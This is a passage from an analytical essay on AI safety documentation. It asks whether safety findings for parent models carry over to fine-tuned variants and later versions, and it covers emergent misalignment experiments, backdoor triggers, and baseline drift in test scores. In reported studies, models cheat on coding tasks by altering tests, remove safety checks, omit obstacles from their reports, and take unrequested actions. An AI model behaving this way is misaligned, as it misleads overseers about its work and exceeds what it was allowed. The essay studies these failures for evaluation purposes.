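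OpenAI also measured refusals this time, at least in part. On the test of know-how behind biological threats, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions, Astra 29.2% and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 only 1.8%. When refusals count as wrong answers, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and Astra 63.3%. The two products have identical weights, but Astra scored 15 points lower on a test meant to measure capability because it refused more often. To estimate how much capability refusals may hide, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct. That score is 85.0% for GPT-Rosalind-6, above the 80% mark. With this adjustment, the model passes OpenAI's marks for High in three of four evaluations.

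These refusals were on exam questions, though, not on requests from someone trying to build a weapon. Infobae reports that OpenAI says the model still refuses such requests, but gives no figure for them.

It is not obvious how a model with unchanged weights can refuse less. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra describes training the model to be able to make adjustments for users flagged as potentially high risk. A similar control, set to reduce refusals, could explain GPT-Rosalind-6, but that is an inference. If it is right, evaluating the no-effect premise for alignment comes down to the fairly narrow question of whether the looser setting changes anything besides refusals.

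Infobae mentions no alignment test of GPT-Rosalind-6, and none of the addendum's headings before the safeguards section is about alignment. The case for carrying over Astra's results therefore seems to depend on the shared weights. Astra has more results to carry over than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI tested whether Astra obeys restrictions, whether it admits that a search tool is broken, and whether it behaves well in realistic work settings. Two outside organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also ran their own alignment evaluations. The limits of those tests carry over as well. In a note added on 9 September, OpenAI cautioned that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", which would include biology laboratories.

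The June and October documents are hard to compare. In June, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.4% on tasks from practising life scientists. In October, Infobae reported 44.0% for the same model on what seems to be the same kind of test, and 61.3% for GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI must have changed the tasks, the scoring or the settings. Comparing the old model's June score with the new model's October score would wrongly suggest that the series had got slightly worse.

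### GPT-5.5 Pro and identical weights

The claim that GPT-5.5's safety results are "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro also depends on the two models sharing weights, so it is *reasoned*. OpenAI looked for cases where the no-effect premise might fail and tested Pro separately in them, which is better practice than the June biology card followed.

The biology scores in the table above give a rough check on the word "strong". Pro runs on about ten times GPT-5.5's computing budget per task. Across the six tests, its scores differ from GPT-5.5's by an average of 2.4 points, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5's differ by 3.1. Some of the difference is noise, but extra computation changed the scores on these tests almost as much as extra training did. Identical weights are therefore weaker evidence of similar capability than they seem when the variant uses much more computation per answer.

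The value of the parent's alignment findings for a variant depends on how the variant uses its extra computation. Suppose it makes ten independent attempts at each task, and each attempt can act through tools and has a 0.1% chance of doing something seriously wrong. The chance that at least one does is about 1%, ten times the parent's rate. If the attempts only produce text and the system discards the bad ones before answering, the rate could fall below the parent's.

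### How many clean runs confirm an inherited finding

A developer can replace the no-effect premise with a test of the variant, but for rare behaviour the test has to be large. Suppose the parent misbehaves in 0.1% of runs. If the variant's true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

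(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the developer can rule out only failure rates above about 1%, ten times the parent's. A variant that fails in 0.5% of runs, five times as often as its parent, would still have a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. To rule out failure rates above 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 clean runs. To rule out rates above 0.01%, the rate of severe misbehaviour for GPT-5.5, it needs about 30,000.

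Even 3,000 runs may not be enough to answer the question, because a variant exactly as safe as its parent would produce about three failures on average, with only a 5% chance of none. Running both models and comparing their failure rates is usually more sensible, but it takes even more runs. A developer needs roughly 18,500 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

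Imperfect grading further increases the number of runs needed. When OpenAI checked the monitor it used on GPT-5.5, the monitor caught 97.6% of clear severity 3 cases but only 69% of borderline ones. If a monitor catches 69% of cases, 3,000 runs with nothing flagged rule out only rates above 0.14%. The runs must also cover different scenarios, since repeating one scenario 3,000 times provides evidence only about that scenario.

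Some developers do test variants on something like this scale. Anthropic ran roughly 440 sessions to check Fable 5 with its safeguards on, which would have been enough to rule out failure rates above about 0.7% if no session had contained a failure. GPT-6 Cyber refrained from attacking a system outside its permitted target in 99.93% of test runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). A figure that precise implies at least 1,300 runs.

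A few hundred test runs can reveal a serious decline in safety, but they cannot confirm that the variant is as safe as its parent. If a change has raised the failure rate to 1%, 300 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

### The case for inheriting findings

One good reason for developers not to repeat every test on a variant is cost. For its test on coding sessions, OpenAI had to build a simulator so realistic that a model asked to pick out the genuine session did little better than chance. People then reviewed groups of flagged cases. Outside evaluators also need time with each model. But most of this expense goes into building a test, and running an existing automated test on a second model costs far less. Cost is therefore a better reason to skip a new round of expert probing for a small variant than to skip the automated tests in the parent's card.

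Another argument for inheritance is speed. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 came out 41 days after GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 36 days later. A three-month assessment would have delayed a useful research tool until well after its parent had a successor. Yet GPT-Rosalind-5.5 remained the newest model in its series for almost five months, long enough to publish alignment results after the launch.

Many changes are also too small to matter, and testing them all produces false alarms. A developer that checks 20 unaffected properties, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one. If every minor update required a full report, developers would have a reason to postpone updates, including those that fix safety problems. This supports concentrating on the properties a change is most likely to affect, as OpenAI did by focusing on biology. But OpenAI left out the effect of loosening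 refusals, the other change it had deliberately made.

Limited access is the strongest consideration for a model like GPT-Rosalind. A model used by a few vetted laboratories has fewer chances to fail than one used by millions of people, and OpenAI can contact each laboratory if something goes wrong. But access can widen after the report is published. OpenAI described GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as a research preview in June. On 11 September, it opened the series to eligible organisations worldwide (OpenAI, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, 2026). Restricted access also excludes most of the independent researchers who would otherwise test the model, so the developer's own results may be the only ones available.

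## Experiments on whether safety findings survive further training

Researchers have tested whether narrow training leaves other behaviour unchanged by training a model on one task and then measuring behaviour unrelated to it. Models trained on bad answers, or rewarded for cheating, tend to get worse in other ways too. Training on harmless data damages alignment much less, but it often makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

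### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

The best-known experiment appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and in *Nature* in January 2026. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning to the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

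*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. According to the paper's supplement, the researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence, then counted those below 30 for alignment as misaligned. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while the small GPT-4o-mini showed almost no effect.

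Three control models help to locate the cause. The first was trained on secure code, the second on examples of complying with harmful requests, and the third on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it, for instance to teach a class. None became misaligned in the same way. The third control is the most informative because only the apparent intent behind the code differed. It is also the closest to a security model trained to write exploits for people who openly ask for them.

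The insecure-code model still usually refused explicitly harmful requests, so it could have passed if a developer had rerun only the parent's refusal tests. Refusals and alignment need separate tests, and even a measured refusal score like the one for codex-1 is weak evidence of whether a model will deceive its user.

When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the form of Python code, all the insecure models gave more misaligned answers, including some models that had seemed fine in ordinary conversation. They also trained a model to misbehave only when the request contained a particular trigger. Repeating a parent model's chat-based tests on a coding variant may therefore miss the setting in which the variant behaves worst.

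### Replications with bad advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field, they generated 6,000 questions with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the fields, and slightly more so when the errors were subtle. Training on the correct answers did not have this effect.

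Later work supports the same conclusion. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that training on bad data led to misaligned answers in 16.67% to 35% of cases across several models and fields, while matching training on good data rarely produced any. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied the harmful share from none to all. Harmful advice shifted the models towards self-interested behaviour and compliance with harmful requests far more than correct advice did.

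Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training and found a pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", that is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it artificially made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad car advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits. If this is right, the quality of the training data predicts alignment much better than its subject does.

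How much bad data it takes to cause misalignment is less clear. In the OpenAI experiments, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers in the training data were wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the data was bad. The toxic persona pattern was already more active at 5% bad data, when measured misalignment was still 0%.

### Harmless training data

Commercial developers don't usually train models on bad advice deliberately, so studies of fine-tuning on harmless data are closer to what they do. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions could make a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

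Recent studies confirm that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals in small open models. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset cut the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to between 60.5% and 65.5% on three sets of harmful requests. Training on medical exam questions also weakened refusals. A plausible reason, given in *DataShield* (2026), is that after harmless fine-tuning a model still recognises harmful requests but has become more compliant in general. This is not very surprising, because fine-tuning data consist mostly of requests followed by helpful answers.

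Medical fine-tuning has had uneven effects on the safety of released models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares several medical models with their parent models and finds no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. Safety improved consistently in UltraMedical and declined in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. In MedGemma, Google's medical version of its open Gemma models, the effect depended on the model's size. "Medical fine-tuning" therefore appears to be too broad a category to support a general claim that models keep or lose their parents' safety.

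Specialised training can make a model less dependable even in its own field. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, with a version fine-tuned on medical texts. The medical version did worse on every safety-relevant measure, including how it handled contradictory information. One failure measure rose from 0.211 in the original to 0.294 in the medical version, and in one stress test the increase was 83%.

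The results for alignment are more reassuring. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several sets of human-written answers, some good and some faulty. Among the resulting models that stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, whichever dataset was used.

The exception was a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer everything. Before any further training, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, mostly in a few narrow areas such as dangerous replies to people with everyday problems. Training it on harmless human data raised the rate to as much as three times that level. OpenAI doesn't know whether other slightly misaligned models would react the same way. The result suggests that loosening refusals and adding new data could have a combined effect that neither has alone, which matters for variants such as GPT-Rosalind-5.5. That model is far from helpful-only,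 though, since OpenAI loosened its refusals only for biology.

### Coding models that learn to cheat

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and a grader rewards success, carries a different risk, called reward hacking. For example, if the grader checks only whether a program passes its tests, the model can earn the reward by altering the tests. This can happen even when the training data contains no bad examples.

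Wang and colleagues studied a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. By the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time. A comparison model trained on the same kind of tasks with a stricter grader almost never cheated, so the difference came from the grader rather than from coding practice.

Both models scored 0% on the main test of emergent misalignment. On narrower tests, the cheating model was more likely than the other to answer confidently when a question required tools it did not have, and more likely to remove safety checks when doing so helped it reach a goal. Both increases also appeared in a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on examples of cheating. Chowdhury and colleagues had already found false answers of this kind in a pre-release version of o3, the parent of codex-1, so the problem isn't limited to models trained for experiments.

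Models can also learn to cheat from their training data. Developers often train a new model on another model's solutions, some of which may be cheats. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) introduces a test environment that separates the tests that give the reward from a mathematical check of the answer, so researchers can count cheats exactly. Small open models learned to cheat when 1% of the data consisted of cheating solutions. Later reinforcement learning amplified the cheating and spread it beyond the original kind of task. A reviewer could miss cheats at that rate, which amounts to 60 examples in a dataset of 6,000.

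The main evidence that safety behaviour can survive further training comes from *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon and Duke University. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters after reinforcement learning on maths or code with automatically checkable answers. It reports that the models maintained or improved their safety behaviour across five sets of unsafe requests, about 1,400 in all.

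They also derive a limit on how far such training can move a model. Suppose a model can approach a request in several ways. Let *g* be the chance that an approach earns the reward and *s* the chance that it is safe. Training multiplies the odds of each approach by *w* = exp(*g*/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the parent. The change in the safety rate then satisfies

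|change in safety| ≤ |Cov(*s*, *w*)| / E[*w*],

with the covariance and the average taken over the parent's answers. If safe approaches earn the reward as often as unsafe ones, the covariance is zero and safety stays where it was.

The same formula shows how a weak grader can increase cheating. Suppose a parent model cheats in 1% of its attempts at a coding task, and cheating always passes while honest work passes half the time. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of cheating by exp(5), or about 148, which raises the share of cheating attempts from 1% to 60%. The Amazon result and OpenAI's cheating model therefore don't contradict each other, because Amazon studied training where safety and reward were roughly unrelated, while OpenAI studied training that rewarded misconduct.

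However, I would put less weight on the theorem than on the experiments, because the theorem assumes that the answer to each request is optimised separately. In that idealised setting, training on a coding task cannot change what the model says about medicine unless medical answers also earn rewards. Real models use the same weights for every request, which is how emergent misalignment spreads from code to unrelated topics such as marriage.

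### Cheap repairs

Misalignment of this kind is often easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%, although that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, the rates of some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after further training.

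Developers can also protect refusals during training. The method in *RefusalGuard* preserves more of them than ordinary fine-tuning does, though the model performs slightly worse on the new task. A developer that mixes in safety data, or finishes with a round of safety training, may therefore avoid most of the damage the experiments describe. This makes the order of training important, and OpenAI has not disclosed it for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Repairs also have to be checked, so the released model needs testing whether or not its developer took precautions.

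### How closely the experiments resemble products

The experiments vary a great deal in how much they resemble a commercial variant.

| Study | Change to the model | Closest documented variant |
|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o, 6,000 answers with hidden security flaws | None |
| Wang and colleagues, correct advice | GPT-4o, 6,000 sound answers in one field | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, cheating | o3-mini family, reinforcement learning with a weak grader | codex-1, if its graders rewarded cheats |
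| Cho and colleagues | Qwen2.5, reinforcement learning on maths or code | codex-1, if they did not |
| *RefusalGuard* | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless medical or general data | GPT-Rosalind-5.5, without added safety training |

The matches are loose because OpenAI's products are much larger than the Qwen and Llama models. The effect of size on refusals is uncertain, though larger models have been more prone to emergent misalignment. GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-Rosalind-6 don't belong in the table because they have the same weights as their parent models.

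Some of the laboratory models are also too damaged to stand in for a product, because a company would be unlikely to release a model so inconsistent. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked various models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and counted the incompatible positions each model took. Leading commercial models averaged 1.06 positions per question. Narrowly fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 were less consistent, and the insecure-code version gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Mixing harmless data into two politically slanted datasets restored consistency, though in only a few trials.

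The measured rates are also unreliable. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Some of what researchers call emergent misalignment may be a general disturbance that any unusual training causes. That weakens the theory about personas, but it gives developers no more reason to rely on the original model's alignment findings after fine-tuning, because the harmless data also changed the score.

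Private checks would catch the obvious cases. If a variant gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, a tester who sampled 20 answers would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one. The cheating o3-mini model would be harder to catch, because it passed the broad test and failed only when researchers looked for particular kinds of deception. In a similar case, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol left obstacles out of their reports, though the cause may be different.

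Good safety results from earlier variants are only limited evidence that a new variant is safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) argues that a robust estimate of safety after fine-tuning takes several rounds of training and testing, because a single round can mislead. For a variant already on sale, it is simpler to test that particular model. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) also favor testing the specific model. They argue that because the change is in the new weights, whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure it. They work for Lexsi Labs, which publishes a tool for this purpose, but their argument does not depend on the tool.

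### Which inheritance claims lose support

These studies cast the most doubt on claims about refusals, such as OpenAI's assertion that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 still refuses hacking requests. Training on harmless data weakened refusals in the studies, so the harmlessness of a variant's new data is a poor reason to expect it to refuse as its parent does. OpenAI's assertion may well be true if the company's safety training worked.

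The same reason is stronger for alignment. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on correct advice or secure code barely changed its alignment, so a biology model trained on sound data probably doesn't become malicious. Coding variants deserve more suspicion because their training may unintentionally reward cheating. A developer that wants to apply the parent model's findings on deception to such a variant should report how often the variant cheated in training and test whether it makes false claims about its work.

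The experiments give little reason to doubt upper limits on unrelated capabilities. Training a model on a few thousand answers about car maintenance doesn't teach it virology, and the side effects researchers found on general ability were mostly losses, which leave an upper limit intact. In the tests by Graham and colleagues, most of the fine-tuned models kept their score on a school maths benchmark, while the two least consistent lost 16 and 20 points. The one complication is that refusals can lower a parent model's score, as they did for GPT-6 Astra in biology, so a more compliant variant could score higher without having learned anything new.

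## Addenda and updates for successive versions of one model

An addendum is least demanding when it covers a new version of a general model that keeps the same purpose, the same users and most of the same safeguards. The developer has to decide which tests to repeat and which earlier version to use as the baseline for comparing scores. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion, because a new version may be safer than the model from three months ago but less safe than last month's.

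### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI published the safety results 24 days later in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares the October version with the one from 15 August. On OpenAI's new mental health test, which covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. On its new emotional reliance test, which covers unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the share rose from 50.7% to 97.6%.

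OpenAI also repeated its tests of other disallowed content, jailbreaks, images and factual accuracy. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44%. All these findings are *measured*. The addendum is *silent* on dangerous capabilities and deception. This is forgivable for such a narrow update, but OpenAI could easily have added a sentence explaining the omission.

GPT-5.1 came out on 12 November in two forms, a conversational Instant model and a Thinking model that reasons for longer. OpenAI's four-page *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) refers back to the parent card by stating that the safeguards are "largely the same as we described in the GPT-5 System Card". The claim is *asserted*, because OpenAI gives no reason for it and does not specify what, if anything, has changed.

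The addendum has new results for disallowed content, jailbreaks and images, but again does not cover alignment. OpenAI kept the High rating in biology. For cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, it wrote that tests of near-final versions showed no plausible chance of reaching High. This finding counts as *reported* because OpenAI published no scores from those tests.

OpenAI called the safety of both models "comparable" to that of their predecessors, but GPT-5.1 Thinking scored lower than GPT-5 Thinking on 10 of the 13 content tests and higher on only two. Most of the gaps look small, but when scores are close to 100%, a small drop can mean a large relative rise in failures. The failure rate rose from 4.7% to 9.9% on sexual content involving minors and from 2.1% to 5.0% on instructions for self-harm. OpenAI acknowledged "light regressions" on harassment, hate and sexual content, but not the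 one on self-harm instructions. It built these tests from difficult cases, so the rates do not describe ordinary use, and it gave no margins of error.

For GPT-5.1 Instant, OpenAI used two baselines:

| Test (% acceptable) | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 25.1 | 94.4 | 88.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8 | 98.6 | 94.5 |

The new version improved on every content test compared with the August version, but its failure rate on the mental health test rose from 5.6% to 11.7% compared with the October version, which users were moving from. OpenAI was right to publish both comparisons, because the August one alone would have shown only improvement. OpenAI also included early measurements from live use, which pointed to a slight improvement in mental health responses, though with low statistical confidence.

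The August model's emotional reliance score is 68.8% here and 50.7% in the October addendum. Both figures describe the same dated version, so the test or its grading must have changed in the 16 days between the two documents. OpenAI had warned in October that the new tests might change. As with the two GPT-Rosalind cards, readers can't safely compare scores from different documents.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in July and August

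OpenAI published three safety documents on GPT-5.6 in 41 days. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) appeared on 26 June, when a small group of partners got access, and the full card followed on 9 July. The third document came on 6 August, when OpenAI released new versions of Sol, the flagship, and Luna, the cheapest model, under the same names.

The new versions did not replace the old ones everywhere. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* explains that the August Sol was optimised for everyday conversation and available only in ChatGPT's Chat section. Work, the section for longer professional tasks, and Codex kept the July version, so a subscriber who used Sol in both Chat and Codex was using two different models.

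The safety document for the new versions, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), labels the models "July" and "August". The labels are needed because the two versions of Sol share a name but have different results. On HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical usefulness and safety, the July Sol scored 60.5 and the August Sol 54.0. The July Luna scored 55.7 and the August Luna 44.1. In August OpenAI presented Sol's 54.0 as a gain of 15.6 points, which is correct as a comparison with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model Sol was replacing in Chat. The July scores appear only in the July card. The lower August scores do not prove that the new training made the models worse, since OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting and does not state which setting it used for the health tests.

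GPT-5.5 Instant is a sensible baseline for people who want to know how their chatbot has changed. Compared with its June update, the August Sol did about as well on most content tests but worse on gore and sexual content. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, its score fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, which means the failure rate tripled. OpenAI describes this decline as statistically significant. It adds that it would keep monitoring and that live experiments showed no increase in bad responses, but it only states the experiments' result, whereas it gives scores for the decline.

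The risk ratings depend on a different comparison, with the July versions. Here OpenAI tested some properties again and inherited others:

| Subject | Evidence for the August Sol | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out proteins that bind | 5.27%, against 7.6% in July | Measured |
| Designing DNA sequences | 12.55%, against 13.7% in July | Measured |
| Refusing risky biology requests | 94.5% safe on dual-use prompts, against 91.1% in July | Measured |
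| Predicting which virus shells will assemble | Not tested, because the result could not change the rating | Reasoned |
| AI self-improvement | Not tested, because general ability was similar to July's | Reasoned |
| Alignment | None | Silent |

OpenAI gave a good example of how to justify skipping a test when it left out the virus-shell test for the August Sol. It uses three tests to judge whether a model might be Critical in biology, and the majority decides. The August Sol had already scored below the threshold on the other two, so the third could not change the rating. The July Sol had scored 0.529 on the virus-shell test, against a threshold of 0.600.

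The argument about self-improvement is weaker. OpenAI ran no tests because Sol has "similar capabilities to July release across several intelligence evaluations", but it does not name those evaluations or give the scores. The comparison also covers only Sol, although the rating applies to Luna too.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI tested near-final checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved late in training. It says that no training after those checkpoints was meant to improve hacking skills. It placed both models below Critical because their abilities were similar to those of the July versions. The table of simulated network attacks has no July column, so readers cannot use it to check this similarity. It shows that the August Sol succeeded in 10 of 12 scenarios and GPT-5.5 in 12 of 13.

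The August document also leaves out the more informative of OpenAI's two prompt injection tests. In July OpenAI published results for both, one with hostile instructions in connected services and a harder one with attacks through search and function calls. The July Sol scored 100% on the first and 91.0% on the second. The August document reports only the first, on which the new Sol scored 100% and its predecessor 99.8%, which left almost no room to show a difference. On 3 August OpenAI added material to the July card on attacks by GPT-Red, its automated attacker, but three days later it published no GPT-Red results for the August models.

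The lack of alignment information matters because OpenAI warned in the July card that, in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though still rarely. The August Sol was not for use in Codex, which limits the danger, but OpenAI does not make that argument in the document.

### GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2 Sol

OpenAI extended its use of addenda further in October 2026, when it documented GPT-6.1 Terra, a much cheaper model, in an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI rates Terra Critical in cybersecurity, as it does Astra, and keeps the protections it built for Astra. OpenAI also found that Terra resisted prompt injection well and was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and be honest about its limitations, though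 Help Net Security gives no figures for these findings.

The new Terra uses Astra's safeguards, but its behaviour is compared with that of the older GPT-5.6 Terra. That comparison is useful to a customer who is upgrading, but a reader of an addendum to Astra's card also needs to know whether the new Terra behaves as well as Astra, and an improvement on GPT-5.6 Terra does not show that. The new Terra also costs a tenth as much per token as Astra, so an attacker can make about ten times as many attempts to probe the safeguards for the same money. Evidence that the safeguards work on Astra may therefore not be enough for the new Terra.

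The baseline and the reasoning effort can both make an improvement look larger or smaller. On OpenAI's internal test of prompts designed to cause errors, the new Terra model's error rate at low effort was 16.7%, down from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. At maximum effort it was 4.3%, a fall of 18 points. The 16.7% and 4.3% rates measure how often the new model errs on this test, while the size of the drop also depends on the older model's error rate.

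Using one name for several versions also became routine. OpenAI updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna in October and split Sol again in November. It launched GPT-6.2 Sol for Work, Codex and outside developers on 17 November, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares that model with GPT-6.1 Sol. Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) reports that a version for everyday conversation reached Chat six days later. That version's scores are compared with GPT-6's, so the two models called GPT-6.2 Sol have different baselines as well as different uses. Exame lists gains in reading images, following instructions and searching the web, but no safety results.

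### How small declines add up

A developer that compares each version only with the last one can accept a series of small declines without ever noticing the total. This is baseline drift. The August 2026 document makes it possible to look for it, because OpenAI lists several generations of ChatGPT's chat models side by side. The clearest case is a test that combines images with requests for hateful content:

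| Version | Safe responses (%) | Failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 99.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.6 | 1.4 |

The failure rate rose sevenfold over the whole series, although no change between successive versions was larger than 0.6 points and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the August Sol and its predecessor.

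Whether a decline is statistically significant depends heavily on which earlier model is the baseline. OpenAI does not give the number of test cases, but if there were 1,000 for each model, failures would rise from 8 to 14 between the last two models. Two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about 29% of the time. Between the first model and the last, failures would rise from 2 to 14, a difference that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A developer could properly test each release against the previous one, find no significant decline each time, and still end up with a clearly worse model.

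This example shows how drift can escape notice, but it is not evidence of a general decline in OpenAI's models. It is the steadiest decline among 15 content tests that cover all five versions. If the models were equally safe and their scores came in random order, any one test would have a 1 in 120 chance of falling at every step, and the chance of at least one such run across 15 independent tests would be about 12%. Other scores improved over the same period, including safe responses on images related to self-harm, which rose from 87.1% to 92.3%.

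Comparing only with the oldest model could instead hide a recent decline. In the long conversations about self-harm, the August Sol scored 90.1%, well above GPT-5.3 Instant's 81.6%, even though failures had recently tripled. A developer needs both comparisons, as OpenAI made for GPT-5.1 Instant.

OpenAI usually gives readers the scores they need to work out cumulative change but doesn't report that change itself. In August it printed the older scores but based its written conclusions mainly on the comparison with GPT-5.5 Instant. The health results in the July card go back as far as GPT-5. On HealthBench Hard, a more difficult set of health questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.1, better than GPT-5.5's 31.5 but below GPT-5's 34.7. These scores are adjusted for answer length. Without the adjustment, the fall since GPT-5 is much larger, from 41.6 to 31.1, because GPT-5.6 Sol writes shorter answers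 and longer ones tend to earn more points.

Readers cannot reliably fill the gaps by combining results from old cards, because OpenAI changes its tests and takes comparison scores from recent snapshots of its older models. A column headed "GPT-5.5" may therefore describe a later version than the one in the GPT-5.5 card. The best solution is to keep a fixed version of an old model and run it on every new edition of a test. OpenAI did something similar on 22 September, when it revised some alignment tests and published Astra's results on the new editions in the Astra card's appendix about Sol and Luna.

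### Anthropic's fixed reference point and Google's linked cards

In August 2025, Anthropic published an addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 that relied on the system card for Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time had a rule for gradual changes in dangerous capabilities. Anthropic compared each new model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, however many releases had come between them, so small gains added up. It had to do a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The rule did not apply to refusals or honesty, where a slow decline could still go unnoticed.

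Anthropic wrote a full new system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 instead of an addendum. This takes more work, but fewer of the findings depend on the June card.

Google often links a model's card to the card for a larger or smaller model rather than an earlier one. Its card for Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper model, refers readers to the card for the larger Gemini 3 Pro. The usual argument is that a smaller model is unlikely to be more dangerous than a larger one in the same family. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 support this in cybersecurity, where the August version of Luna, the smaller model, failed five simulated attacks and the August version of Sol failed two. The biology results are less clear. Luna scored 82.97% on practical know-how behind biological threats, higher than Sol, but the score counts refusals as correct answers, so Luna may have gained from refusing more.

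Size is a poorer guide to safe behaviour. On the harder prompt injection test in July, the mid-sized Terra scored 94.6%, ahead of Sol at 91.0% and Luna at 89.7%. A report on a larger model can therefore help set an upper limit on what a smaller one can do, but the smaller model still needs its own tests of refusals and prompt injection.

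## Browsing and computer-use agents: Operator, deep research and ChatGPT agent

An agent that controls a web browser can email the wrong person or pay for the wrong item before its user notices, whereas a user can ignore a chat model's bad answer. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic pioneered such agents with a beta programme in 2024. OpenAI released three agent products in the first seven months of 2025 and published four safety documents on them, each with a different mix of new tests and findings carried over from earlier work.

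### Risks that come with tools

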